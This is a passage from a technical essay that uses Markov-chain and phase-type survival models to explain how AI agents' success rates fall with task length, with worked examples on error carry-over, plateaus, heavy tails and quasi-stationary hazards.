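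An estimate of the recovery rate has to count errors and repairs in successful runs as well as failed ones. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 31% of them, something flagged a deviation but no response removed it. This doesn't show that the recovery rate is zero, because the annotator recorded the earliest error in each run whose consequences led to the failure, and an error that the agent had fixed would not have led to the failure. The same procedure would find no repairs in the failed runs of an agent that fixes 80% of its errors.

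Even if some stages are harder than others, average success over many tasks still falls exponentially with task length, provided every task draws its stages independently from the same mix of easy and hard ones. The average stage success probability then replaces 0.9896. The decline is no longer exponential if some tasks consist mainly of hard stages and others mainly of easy ones.

The stages do have to start afresh, though, and some systems are designed to come close to this. The system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* splits the Towers of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and uses voting to catch errors at each one. To have an even chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves for 20 disks, it must keep the chance of an uncorrected error below about one in 1.5 million per move. Voting can make errors that rare because it acts inside each stage, like the repairs in the table.

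A single agent that rereads its own work is less likely to start each stage afresh. In repeated runs on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, when one tool call departed from the usual path, the next was 22.7 percentage points more likely to deviate too. Wang and colleagues, who cite this result, note that the comparison held the model and task fixed, which makes differences in task difficulty a less likely explanation.

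### Errors that carry over

We can change the example to show how carried-over errors affect the curve. An unrepaired error now stays in the work unnoticed and has a 10% chance of ruining the run at each later stage, instead of ruining it immediately. An agent that starts a stage clean therefore ends it clean with probability s = 0.9896 and contaminated with probability 0.0104. To keep the algebra short, we assume the agent never goes back to fix an error it has left behind.

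A run survives n stages if it stays clean throughout, or if an error enters at some stage k and doesn't ruin the run in the remaining n − k stages. Adding these chances over all values of k gives

S(n) = 1.116 × 0.9896^n − 0.116 × 0.9^n.

The second term makes this curve differ from an exponential. It shrinks much faster than the first, so the curve approaches an exponential in the long run.

| Stages | Success, fatal at once | Success, errors carry over | Hazard at this stage, errors carry over |
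|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 90.1% | 96.5% | 0.63% |
| 25 | 77.0% | 85.1% | 0.95% |
| 50 | 59.2% | 66.1% | 1.03% |
| 100 | 35.1% | 39.2% | 1.04% |

The hazard starts at zero because the first error has to enter before it can do any damage. It then climbs to 1.04%, the hazard that restarting stages have from the beginning. By then the curve lags the one for restarting stages by about ten stages, roughly the time a hidden error takes to ruin a run.

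A developer who tested this agent only on short tasks would overestimate its success on long ones. It completes 96.5% of ten-stage tasks, so with a constant hazard it would complete 84% of 50-stage tasks, but it completes only 66%.

These figures count a run as successful even if it ends with a hidden error, and under that rule this agent's hazard rises. If the grader catches hidden errors, only clean runs pass. Their share is 0.9896^n, which falls exponentially from the first stage, so the hazard is constant.

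The contrast is sharper when the agent can repair carried-over errors. In the three-state chain used earlier (q = 0.03, r = 0.20, b = 0.05), the survival hazard starts at zero and rises to 0.55% per step. The clean-end probability falls by 3% at the first step and 2.4% at the second, and the drop per step then shrinks to the same 0.55%. It shrinks because there are few errors to repair early on, and later the repairs offset most of the new errors. The largest eigenvalue of Q, 0.9945, sets this shared limit. The choice of grader can therefore determine whether the same agent's failure rate appears to rise or fall as a task goes on.

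It is harder to say how long real errors stay hidden. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error that led to the failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and its symptom was 67% of the run. This fits a model in which errors carry over. But they define the symptom as the point when the agent hands in the bad result or the run ends, so the gap doesn't show when the run became impossible to save, which could have been as soon as the error occurred.

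### Phases in series

In the hidden-error example, every failed run goes from clean to contaminated to failed. We can extend this to a longer series of phases. If each phase ends at its own constant rate, the total time has a hypoexponential distribution, which is called an Erlang distribution when all the rates are equal.

Such a chain can represent an agent that tolerates several errors before it fails. For example, a coding agent might work around three faulty functions in a program but not four. The phases are then "no errors", "one error", "two errors" and "three errors", and the fourth error ends the run. The model assumes that errors arrive at the same rate however many there already are, and that the agent never fixes any.

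For k phases that each end at rate λ, the agent survives to length t if fewer than k errors have occurred. The number of errors by length t has a Poisson distribution, so

S(t) = e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!].

An agent with four phases and a rate of 0.08 per step spends an average of 12.5 steps in each phase, so its mean time to failure is 50 steps. The table compares it with an agent that has a constant hazard and the same mean.

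| Steps | Survival, four phases | Survival, constant hazard | Hazard per step, four phases | Hazard per step, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.819 | 0.3% | 2% |
| 25 | 0.857 | 0.607 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 50 | 0.433 | 0.368 | 3.6% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.135 | 5.4% | 2% |

The hazard is 8% times the share of surviving runs that have reached the last phase, where they can tolerate no more errors. It starts at zero, because no run begins in that phase, and rises towards 8% as more of the surviving runs reach it. The agent that tolerates errors does better up to about 59 steps and worse after that.

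The relative difference between the two agents is largest when the required success rate is high. The four-phase agent has a T50 of 46 steps and a T99 of about 10, while the constant-hazard agent has a T50 of 35 steps and a T99 of half a step. On very short tasks, the four-phase agent fails only if it makes four errors in quick succession, so its failure probability is close to (λt)⁴/4!. Halving the length of such a task reduces that probability by a factor of about 16, compared with a factor of about 2 under a constant hazard.

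When the phases have different rates, the hazard still starts at zero but rises towards the rate of the slowest phase. Runs that last unusually long have mostly done so by lingering in that phase, so its rate determines how fast they fail. With two phases of rates λ₁ and λ₂, the survival function is

S(t) = (λ₂e^(−λ₁t) − λ₁e^(−λ₂t))/(λ₂ − λ₁),

which is the continuous-time version of the hidden-error curve.

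If one phase is much slower than the others, the success curve can look almost as if the others weren't there. The squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance of the time to failure divided by the square of its mean, measures this effect. It equals 1 for an exponential distribution and is smaller when failures cluster around the mean. For phases in series, the means and variances add, so k equal phases give 1/k, and our four-phase agent has a value of 0.25. If the four phases last 40, 4, 3 and 3 steps on average, the mean is still 50 but the value rises to 0.65, and the curve is much closer to an exponential.

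Repairs have a similar effect because they send a run back to an earlier phase. In the three-state chain, the squared coefficient of variation is 0.51 when the agent can't recover and 0.96 when r = 0.20. With r = 0.20, someone looking only at the survival curve could easily mistake the chain's two transient states for one.

A success curve that stays high and then drops quickly would be evidence for several equal phases. The four-phase agent's T80 is 63% of its T50, compared with 32% under a constant hazard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's T80 was 25% of its T50, so its results don't suggest error tolerance. However, they don't rule it out for individual tasks, because pooling easy and hard tasks flattens the curve.

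### How sharp a cut-off can be

A series of phases makes failures cluster around the mean, and we might hope that a cleverer arrangement of the same number of states would make them cluster more tightly. David Aldous and Larry Shepp proved in *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (1987) that it can't. For any continuous-time chain with n transient states,

variance/mean² ≥ 1/n,

and only the Erlang distribution reaches the bound. Their result settled a long-open question, since people had been trying to improve on Erlang's series by adding loops and other turns.

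The proof uses the mean remaining time, which is the average time to failure from the run's current state. Weng, Yu and Zhu (2026) explain in *Phase-type representations for Strong Stability Preserving Runge–Kutta methods* that the variance of the time to failure equals the expected sum of the squared changes in this quantity along a run. The mean remaining time starts at m, the mean time to failure from the starting state, and ends at zero. It can take at most n different values above zero, one for each transient state, so these values divide the distance from m to zero into at most n gaps. Every run must jump down across each gap at least once. A jump across several gaps adds at least as much to the sum as separate jumps would, because the square of a sum of positive numbers is at least the sum of their squares. The variance is therefore at least the sum of the squared gaps. That sum is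 smallest, at m²/n, when there are n equal gaps of m/n.

This argument assumes that every run starts in the same state. Weng and colleagues show that the bound also holds when the starting state is random, because differences between starting states only add variance.

O'Cinneide (1991), in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization*, proved that the Erlang distribution is the least variable n-phase distribution in the sense of majorization, which is a stronger result than having the smallest variance. Among n-phase chains with the same mean, it gives the smallest average of any convex function of the time to failure. For example, it minimizes the average amount by which runs exceed any chosen length, counting runs that fail earlier as zero.

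Since the standard deviation is at least the mean divided by √n, halving the spread takes four times as many phases. The table gives the best case for a mean of 50 steps, treating length as continuous:

| Phases | Standard deviation (steps) | 90% of runs survive to | 10% of runs survive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5 | 115 |
| 4 | 25 | 22 | 84 |
| 25 | 10 | 38 | 63 |
| 100 | 5 | 44 | 57 |

Even with 100 phases, success takes about 13 steps to fall from 90% to 10%. No finite number of phases can produce an agent that always fails after exactly 50 steps.

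A chain that moves in whole steps can do better, because it can count. With 50 states and a certain move from each to the next, it fails at exactly step 50. Olamaei, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Least Variable Quantum Counting Processes*, proved the corresponding bound for this case:

n × variance ≥ mean × (mean − n).

With four phases and a mean of 50 steps, the smallest possible variance is 575 in discrete time and 625 in continuous time, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters a lot for sharp cut-offs, because a standard deviation of 5 steps around the same mean requires 100 states in continuous time but only 34 in discrete time.

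The bounds also give the minimum number of states needed to match observed failure times. If logged failure times have a mean of 50 steps and a standard deviation of 10, a continuous-time chain needs at least 25 transient states to match them, and a discrete-time chain needs at least 17. A chain with three states named after kinds of error therefore can't fully explain these failure times, whatever its probabilities.

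Some experiments on language models show sudden drops in success at a certain length. A limit at a fixed length, such as a full context window or a step budget, is usually a more plausible explanation than an agent that tolerates dozens of errors arriving at a steady rate. A modeller can represent such a limit by switching to a different Q at that length. This takes one parameter for the position of the drop, and the remaining states can still describe how the agent makes and repairs errors.

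## State structures that give slower decline or a plateau

Phases in series delay failure, so the hazard starts at zero and rises. With phases in parallel, each run enters one phase at the start and stays in it until it fails. The hazard among surviving runs then falls, because runs in riskier phases tend to fail sooner. The hazard also falls if all runs start in the same state but some reach a safer one partway through. If that safer state carries no risk, success levels off.

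### Phases in parallel

Suppose a share p_i of runs has the constant failure rate λ_i. The survival function is then a weighted average of exponentials:

S(t) = p₁e^(−λ₁t) + p₂e^(−λ₂t) + … + p_n e^(−λ_n t).

The time to failure has a hyperexponential distribution. A is a diagonal matrix with diagonal entries −λ_i, and α lists the shares p_i.

To prove that the hazard falls, let w_i(t) = p_i e^(−λ_i t)/S(t) be the share of phase i among the runs that have survived to length t. The hazard is the average rate among those runs:

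h(t) = Σ w_i(t)λ_i.

At t = 0 the shares are p_i, so the hazard starts at the average of all the rates. Differentiating w_i gives w_i′ = w_i(h − λ_i), which means that a phase loses share while its rate is above the current average and gains share while its rate is below. Putting this into the derivative of the hazard gives

h′(t) = Σ λ_i w_i(h − λ_i) = h² − Σ w_i λ_i²,

which is minus the variance of the rates among surviving runs. The variance is positive if the rates differ at all, so the hazard always falls. As t grows, e^(−λt) shrinks most slowly for the smallest λ. That phase's share therefore approaches 100%, and the hazard approaches the smallest rate.

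*The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) gives an ecological example in which several animal species each have a constant death rate. Their combined death rate declines from the average of those rates towards the lowest, although no animal becomes hardier with age.

Suppose half of an agent's runs have a failure rate of 0.1 per step and the other half have a rate of 0.01, with length treated as continuous. The last column shows the success rate we would predict if we measured this agent at 10 steps and assumed a constant hazard.

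| Steps | Survival | Hazard per step | Survivors with the high rate | Constant-hazard prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.055 | 50% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.636 | 0.036 | 29% | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.430 | 0.019 | 9.5% | 0.323 |
| 50 | 0.307 | 0.011 | 1.1% | 0.104 |
| 100 | 0.184 | 0.010 | 0.01% | 0.011 |

By 50 steps almost all the fragile runs have failed, and after that the curve is nearly exponential with a rate of 0.01. The constant-hazard prediction is too low by a factor of 3 at 50 steps and 17 at 100.

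This agent's T50 is 18 steps and its T80 is 4.4 steps. The ratio of T80 to T50 is 24%, close to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%, though many other curves have the same ratio.

Parallel phases also spread out failure times. The squared coefficient of variation is 2.3 here, compared with 1 for an exponential and 0.25 for four equal phases in series. Two parallel phases are enough to make it arbitrarily large, because a small share of runs can have an arbitrarily low failure rate. Clustering failure times tightly, however, takes many phases.

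### Agents that settle

Parallel phases suit a collection of tasks in which each task is either easy or hard from the start. In other cases, the difficulty changes during the run. For example, an agent might have to work out what the user wants and get the software to install before the rest becomes routine.

Suppose that an unsettled agent has a 5% chance of failing and a 5% chance of settling at each step, and otherwise stays unsettled. Once settled, its chance of failing drops to 0.05% per step. Q has rows (0.90, 0.05) and (0, 0.9995). To find S(n), we add the chance that the run is still unsettled, 0.9^n, to the chance that it settled at some step k and survived the remaining n − k steps. Summing over k gives

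S(n) = 0.5025 × 0.9995^n + 0.4975 × 0.9^n.

Survival is 0.673 at 10 steps, 0.493 at 50, 0.478 at 100 and 0.305 at 1,000. Half the runs fail in the first 40 steps, but survival then takes about 1,000 more steps to fall to 30%. The hazard starts at 5%, falls to about 2.6% after 10 steps and 0.1% after 50, and then levels off at 0.05%.

A time horizon can be misleading on a curve this flat. If a developer reduced the unsettled agent's chance of failing at each step from 5% to 4.5%, survival at 10 steps would rise only from 67% to 70%. But T50 would rise from 40 steps to 113, because the nearly flat part of the curve would lie just above 50% instead of just below it. Someone who saw only the two horizons might think the agent had become almost three times as capable at long tasks.

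S(n) would be exactly the same if the runs were a mixture in which 50.25% had a hazard of 0.05% per step from the start and 49.75% had a hazard of 10%. The higher hazard is 10% rather than 5% because runs leave the unsettled state at that rate, either by failing or by settling.

In general, if an unsettled agent fails with probability f and settles with probability s, and a settled agent fails with probability g, the two-state chain gives

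S(n) = w(1 − g)^n + (1 − w)(1 − f − s)^n, where w = s/(f + s − g).

In this family, whether the hazard rises or falls depends only on whether the second state is riskier than the first. If settling makes the agent safer, so that g is less than f, then w lies between 0 and 1, the curve is a mixture, and the hazard falls. If g is greater than f, one of the weights is negative and the hazard rises. The hidden-error curve, with weights of 1.116 and −0.116, is an example of this second case in which f is zero.

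The two accounts of the falling curve imply different results if the agent tries the same task again. In the settling chain, the second attempt has the same prospects as the first, whereas in a mixture of easy and hard tasks, an agent that failed early would probably fail early again. Ord points out that repeated experiments on the same object could distinguish such cases.

### Plateaus and cure models

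If a settled agent can never fail, the settled state becomes a second absorbing state. The only transient state is then "unsettled", Q is the number 0.90, and

N = 1/(1 − 0.90) = 10.

A run spends an average of 10 steps unsettled, with a 5% chance of reaching safety at each, so its probability of ever reaching safety is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The survival function is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9^n, which levels off at 0.5.

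For a larger chain, survival levels off at αN·R_safe, where R_safe is the column of one-step probabilities of becoming safe. This is the formula for eventual success, with becoming safe in place of finishing. In the earlier chain in which a clean agent finished with probability 0.01 per step, survival would level off at 62.5% if the agent became safe instead of finishing.

Medical statisticians have worked with such plateaus since the middle of the 20th century. After some cancer treatments, the proportion of patients without a relapse falls for several years and then stays level, because some of the patients are cured. Bladt and Yslas (2026), in *Cure models*, trace the standard model to Boag in 1949 and to Berkson and Gage in 1952. It divides patients into a cured group and a susceptible group:

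S(t) = (1 − p) + p·S_u(t),

where p is the susceptible share and S_u is the survival function of that group.

In most such models, whether a patient is cured is fixed from the start. Bladt and Yslas use a Markov chain with one absorbing state for the event and another for immunity, so patients can also become immune later. They prove that the survival function still splits into a constant part and a susceptible part. In the notation used here, the constant part is αN·R_safe plus the probability of starting out immune. If a fifth of an agent's runs are safe from the start and the rest follow the chain above, the plateau is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

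Another cure model that they describe assumes a random number of hidden risks, any of which can cause the event. For an agent, these might be traps in a task, such as a misleading file name or a requirement that contradicts another. If the number of traps has a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and F(t) is the probability that a given trap has taken effect by length t, then

S(t) = e^(−θF(t)).

As F(t) approaches 1, the curve levels off at e^(−θ), the probability that a task has no traps. With an average of 0.69 traps per task, this is 50%.

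A lasting plateau is unlikely for agents because, in the Poisson model, it requires the average number of traps, θ, to stay fixed however long the task is. If each additional hour of work brings more traps, θ grows with task length and success keeps declining. A plateau could still describe success well over a limited range of task lengths, for tasks that are hard to start but become repetitive.

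It is also hard to tell a real plateau from a slow decline. The table compares the two settled agents.

| Steps | Settled hazard 0.05% | Settled hazard zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.673 | 0.674 |
| 50 | 0.493 | 0.503 |
| 100 | 0.478 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.305 | 0.500 |

At 100 steps, the gap between 47.8% and 50% would reach two standard errors after about 2,000 runs. At 1,000 steps, fewer than 30 runs would be enough. A level stretch in the data is therefore weak evidence about tasks much longer than those in the benchmark. Finding tasks that an agent always completes doesn't establish a plateau either. GPT-5 never failed on a third of METR's 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, but that share might be smaller for longer tasks.

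### Why the tail is always exponential

Unless some runs become immune to failure, the survival function of any chain with finitely many transient states and fixed transition rates eventually declines at an exponential rate, so the decline can't keep slowing forever. The survival function αe^(At)·1 is a sum of exponentials, sometimes multiplied by powers of t, and the term that shrinks most slowly eventually dominates. For parallel phases, this is the exponential with the smallest failure rate. *Hybrid Risk Processes* (Peralta and Vallejo, 2025) describes the exponential tail as a limitation for insurers, whose largest claims are often bigger than such a tail would suggest.

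A distribution has a heavy tail if its survival function declines more slowly than any exponential. For example, with the survival function 1/(1 + t), doubling a long task length only halves the success probability. Phase-type distributions can still approximate heavy-tailed ones as closely as we like, because only the absolute error has to be small. If the true success probability at some length is 0.1%, a chain that gives practically zero is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

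For example, METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a horizon of one human hour is S(t) = 1/(1 + t), where t is in hours. Gauss–Laguerre quadrature, a standard numerical method, gives five failure rates and five shares whose mixture approximates this curve.

| Task length | True curve | Five parallel phases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 hours | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 4 hours | 20.0% | 18.3% |
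| 10 hours | 9.1% | 3.7% |
| 30 hours | 3.2% | 0.02% |

The mixture's hazard can't fall below the smallest of its five rates, 0.26 per hour. The true hazard, 1/(1 + t), is already below that at 3 hours.

Other choices of rates would extend the match without requiring many phases. *Exponential sum approximations of finite completely monotonic functions* (2023) cites a theorem of Braess and Hackbusch about approximating mixtures of exponentials with a limited number of exponentials. The largest error of the best approximation shrinks at least geometrically as that number grows, on any bounded range of lengths that excludes zero. A handful of phases could therefore describe the results of a benchmark whose tasks run from a minute to 30 hours as well as a heavy-tailed curve does. The finite chain would then differ from that curve only on tasks longer than any in the benchmark, where it would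 predict lower success.

### Power laws from mixtures

A mixture of constant hazards can have a heavy tail if the rates come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that the failure rate λ varies between tasks according to a gamma distribution with shape a and rate parameter b. Its density is proportional to λ^(a−1)e^(−bλ), its mean is a/b, and a larger a means less relative variation. To get the success curve, we average e^(−λt) over this distribution:

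S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) × b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ)/Γ(a) dλ,

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity and Γ(a) is the constant that makes the density integrate to 1. Combining the exponentials gives e^(−(b+t)λ), so the integrand is another gamma density, now with parameter b + t, apart from a factor of b^a/(b + t)^a. The density integrates to 1, which leaves

S(t) = (b/(b + t))^a.

At lengths much greater than b, this is a power law, a constant times t^(−a). The hazard is a/(b + t), which is also the average rate among surviving runs. Their rates still have a gamma distribution, but with b + t in place of b.

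With a = 1, the curve is b/(b + t), which is METR's logistic curve with β = 1 and a 50% horizon of b. So if each task had its own constant hazard, and those hazards were exponentially distributed across tasks, the pooled success rate would follow that curve exactly.

The next table gives four agents with a T50 of one human hour.

| Distribution of failure rates | T99 | Success at 4 hours | Success at 10 hours |
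|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 52 seconds | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 44 seconds | 14.2% | 3.8% |
| Gamma, a = 1 | 36 seconds | 20.0% | 9.1% |
| Gamma, a = 1/2 | 24 seconds | 27.7% | 18.0% |

Differences in failure rate between tasks change success at 10 hours by a factor of up to 180, but change T99 by a factor of only about 2. For very short tasks, the chance of failure is approximately the average failure rate times the task length, so the spread of rates affects T99 only by changing the average failure rate that corresponds to a given T50.

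The gamma distribution isn't the only one that gives a power law. Ord assumes that rates are uniform between 0 and some maximum K, which gives

S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt))/(Kt).

For large t this is close to 1/(Kt), so doubling the length of a long task halves the success probability. The tail depends on how many tasks have rates near zero, because the agent still completes those tasks at great lengths. The uniform distribution and the gamma distribution with a = 1 both have a constant, positive density near zero and give a tail proportional to 1/t. Ord notes that if every rate is above some positive minimum, however small, the tail eventually becomes exponential again. In a finite mixture without a plateau, the smallest rate is such a minimum.

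Ord takes a discrete-step version of his argument from Laplace's urn calculations. If the chance p of failing at each step is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average chance of completing n steps, (1 − p)^n, is 1/(n + 1). An agent that has completed n steps then has a 1/(n + 2) chance of failing at the next one.

The hazard within each task needn't even be constant. If it rises in proportion to length, as kt, and k is uniform between 0 and K, the survival function is

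S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt²/2))/(Kt²/2).

This survival function has a tail of 2/(Kt²), so the pooled hazard rises at first and then falls as 2/t, even though the hazard within each task keeps rising. Ord shows that the result is similar if the hazard within tasks grows as any power of t, but that the heavy tail disappears if it grows exponentially.

In survival analysis, a random factor that multiplies an individual's hazard is called a frailty. Bladt and Yslas (2021), in *Heavy-tailed phase-type distributions*, extend the idea to whole Markov chains by multiplying all the transition rates by the same random number. For an agent, this would mean that errors, corrections and failures all occur faster on some tasks than on others, by the same factor. Dividing all the rates by a number multiplies the time to failure by that number. If the number has no upper limit, the time to failure always has a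 heavy tail.

A heavy tail doesn't require a continuous range of rates, but it does require infinitely many states. *Fitting phase-type scale mixtures to heavy-tailed data and distributions* (2017) uses chains of this kind with only a few parameters. For a simple example, put half of the runs in a phase with failure rate 1/2, a quarter in a phase with rate 1/4, an eighth in a phase with rate 1/8, and so on. Doubling t has the same effect as moving every run to the phase with twice its rate, and working through the sum gives

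S(2t) = (S(t) + e^(−t))/2.

Once t is large, e^(−t) is negligible, so doubling the length halves the success probability. If we stop after ten phases, this rule holds approximately over a wide range of lengths, then fails when most surviving runs are in the last phase.

### Which curves are mixtures of exponentials

By Bernstein's theorem, constant hazards that differ between tasks could have produced a given success curve if and only if the curve is completely monotone. This means that the curve is never negative, its first derivative is never positive, its second derivative is never negative, and so on with alternating signs. The exponential e^(−λt) has this property because each differentiation multiplies it by −λ, and an average of such exponentials has it too.

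Bernstein proved that the converse also holds. If S(t) is completely monotone and S(0) = 1, there is a probability distribution W of failure rates for which

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) dW(λ).

Actuaries use the theorem to model insurance losses. *Modeling Losses with the Mixed Exponential Distribution* argues that derivatives that alternate in sign are a reasonable assumption for most loss distributions, except perhaps for small losses.

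To apply the theorem to the Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k), we don't need to calculate every derivative. Write the curve as f(g(t)) with f(x) = e^(−x) and g(t) = (t/s)^k. The derivative of g is a positive constant times t^(k−1). If k is at most 1, this is a power of t with an exponent of zero or less, so it is completely monotone. By the chain rule,

−(d/dt) f(g(t)) = −f′(g(t)) × g′(t).

Since f is completely monotone, so is −f′. The right-hand side is therefore a completely monotone function evaluated at g(t), times another completely monotone function. Each further differentiation gives a sum of such products and reverses the overall sign, so the derivatives of f(g(t)) alternate in sign. By Bernstein's theorem, every Weibull curve with shape k at most 1 is a mixture of exponentials.

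The same proof works for the log-logistic curve 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which METR uses, when β is at most 1. We replace f(x) with 1/(1 + x), which is also completely monotone. Most fits to agents fall within these ranges. METR's ratios of T50 to T80 correspond to a β of roughly 0.8 to 1, and Ord reports that Hamilton's estimates of the Weibull shape cluster around 0.6.

When k or β is greater than 1, the hazard starts at zero and rises. A mixture of constant hazards can't do this, because its hazard starts at the average rate and falls. A heavy-tailed curve isn't necessarily such a mixture. *An Algorithm for Fitting Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Generalized Hyperexponentials* gives the lognormal as an example of a heavy-tailed distribution whose density isn't completely monotone.

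The "falling hazard" agent in the first table of success probabilities, for which S(t) = 2^(−√t) with t in hours, can be written as a mixture in which the failure rates have a Lévy distribution. Half of the tasks have a rate below 0.53 per hour and 12% are below 0.1 per hour, but 5% have a rate above one per minute. The average rate is infinite, which is why this agent's 99% horizon is less than a second, while the gamma mixtures with the same T50 have 99% horizons of 24 seconds or more.

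Bernstein's theorem establishes only that such a mixture exists, not that agents' results actually come from one.

### A five-phase Weibull

A Weibull curve with a low shape parameter is a mixture of exponentials, so its hazard falls over time. *Stable and practical semi-Markov modelling of intermittently-observed data* (Jackson, 2025) shows that whether a five-phase approximation also has a falling hazard depends on how its phases are connected. Jackson needed phase-type versions of the Weibull for medical studies that record a patient's condition only at occasional visits. He chose a five-phase chain whose first three moments (the averages of T, T² and T³) match the Weibull's.

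For Weibull shape parameters below 1, the approximation's hazard falls over most of the range, as it should. But for shapes of about 0.7 or less, it rises again in the upper tail, where the true Weibull hazard continues to fall. The approximation also misses the steep drop in the hazard at very short times. Adding phases only allows the family to match higher shapes, for which the hazard rises, so it doesn't solve either problem.

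The rise comes from the structure of the chain. In Jackson's family, some runs have a single exponential phase and the rest also pass through four equal phases in series. Solving the moment equations for a Weibull with shape 0.6 and scale 1 puts about 5% of runs on the longer path. These runs last about 11 units on average, compared with about 1 unit for the other 95%.

The hazard falls at first because the short runs fail and leave the long ones. It reaches a minimum of about 0.13 at a length of about 7, where 4% of runs survive. Almost all of these survivors are on the longer path, and as they advance through its phases the hazard climbs towards 0.41. The true Weibull hazard instead keeps falling, from 0.28 at a length of 7 to 0.18 at 20.

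Jackson didn't aim to reproduce the Weibull exactly, and he doubts that real data follow it. But the longest agent tasks lie in the upper tail, so an analyst who used this family for a curve with a low shape parameter could find a rising hazard there that came entirely from the approximation. Parallel phases avoid this problem because their hazard never rises. For the same reason, they can't detect a real rise, so an analyst who wants to test for one should compare several structures.

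### Chains whose rates change with length

The tail of a finite chain can also be heavy if its transition rates change as the task goes on. Albrecher and Bladt (2018), in *Inhomogeneous phase-type distributions and heavy tails*, introduced this class. The simplest version multiplies all the rates by the same function c(t), so the chain has matrix c(t)A at length t and

S(t) = αe^(A·C(t))·1,

where C(t) is the integral of c from 0 to t. This is an ordinary chain that runs on a different clock. If c(t) falls, the clock slows down, and the agent makes errors, corrects them and fails less and less often per unit of length.

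With one transient state and a failure rate of 1, the clock C(t) = ln(1 + (t/h)^β) gives S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which is METR's logistic curve. The clock C(t) = t^k gives a Weibull curve. Bladt and Yslas list the corresponding clocks for chains with several states. These chains keep the same kind of tail but allow more varied curves at shorter task lengths.

We can put the three-state chain of clean, contaminated and failed runs on a slowing clock. Keep the rates of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.05 per step for errors, recoveries and failures, and let C(t) = 100 × ln(1 + t/100), so that the clock runs at full speed at first, at half speed after 100 steps and at a tenth of full speed after 900. Survival at 100 steps rises from 59% to 70%, and at 1,000 steps it rises from 0.4% to 27.5%. At long lengths the curve is approximately

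S(t) = 1.02 × (1 + t/100)^(−0.546).

On the ordinary clock, this chain's hazard settles at 0.00546 per step. On the slowing clock, success eventually falls as a power law whose exponent is 100 times that rate, or 0.546. The hazard still starts at zero and rises while the first errors accumulate, then falls as the clock slows, a shape that no mixture of constant hazards can produce.

*Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data* (2020) points out that an ordinary chain needs many phases to match a distribution that looks very different from a combination of exponentials, and that using so many can seem unnatural. Rescaling time can drastically reduce the number of phases, especially for heavy tails.

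But a single clock slows every transition equally. If an agent makes fewer errors as it becomes familiar with a codebase, we would expect it to fix the remaining ones at least as quickly as before, so the error rate should fall while the recovery rate stays the same or rises. The matrix then changes by more than a common factor. *Parameter Estimation for Time-Scaled Inhomogeneous Phase-Type Distributions from Discrete Observations* (Baltazar-Larios and Quintos, 2025) notes that matrices at different times typically don't commute in such models, so the order of multiplication matters. The formula with C(t) then no longer applies, but we can still give each short stretch of the task its own matrix, as in the earlier example of reading and then editing a codebase.

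A slowing clock and a mixture can also give identical curves. With one state, a failure rate of a and c(t) = 1/(b + t), the hazard is a/(b + t), the same as in the gamma mixture. With the slowing clock, the hazard falls as the agent works on a task. In the mixture, the hazard for each task does not fall, but the overall hazard does, because the agents that survive a long time are mostly those that started on easier tasks.

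## When the failure rate settles to a constant

A success curve can become exponential even when the agent's risk differs from state to state. In the clean–contaminated–failed chain, only a contaminated run can fail. Yet with a recovery probability of r = 0.20 per step, the hazard is almost constant after about ten steps. With r = 0, the hazard also approaches a constant, but so slowly that most runs fail before it settles.

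Demographers found the same pattern in human deaths. They long assumed that the death rate rises exponentially with age, until Greenwood and Irwin observed that it sometimes levels off among the very old (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011, *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes*). A Markov chain can produce such a plateau even while every individual's risk keeps changing.

### The spread among surviving runs

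Take the runs that have not failed after n steps and let the row vector p_n hold the share of them in each transient state. It is αQ^n divided by the sum of its entries:

p_n = αQ^n / (αQ^n·1).

The hazard at the next step is p_n·f, where f is the column of one-step failure probabilities. Since f never changes, the hazard can change only when the distribution p_n does.

In the example with r = 0.20, the contaminated share of surviving runs starts at zero and goes to 3%, 5.2%, 6.7% and 7.9% over the first four steps. It grows more slowly each time, because the more contaminated runs there are, the more of them recover or fail. To find where the growth stops, suppose that a share c of surviving runs is contaminated. One step later the share is

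(0.03(1 − c) + 0.75c) / (1 − 0.05c).

The numerator includes runs that have just picked up an error and those that were already contaminated and stayed so. The denominator excludes the runs that failed. Setting the fraction equal to c gives 0.05c² − 0.28c + 0.03 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 0.109. Once 89% of the surviving runs are clean and 11% are contaminated, those shares stay constant, and the hazard is 0.05 × 0.109, or 0.55% per step.

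Such a spread is a quasi-stationary distribution. The number of surviving runs keeps shrinking, but the mix of states among them stays the same. In matrix form it is a row vector u of shares that satisfies

uQ = ρu

for some number ρ. Adding up the entries on both sides shows that ρ is the probability of surviving one step from this spread. If runs start with the spread u, then S(n) = uQ^n·1 = ρ^n, so the hazard is exactly 1 − ρ from the first step. Méléard and Villemonais prove the corresponding result for Markov processes in general, provided absorption is certain. Runs that survive to time s have the same spread as at the start, so S(s + t) = S(s)S(t), and only an exponential satisfies that equation.

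### Why the spread converges

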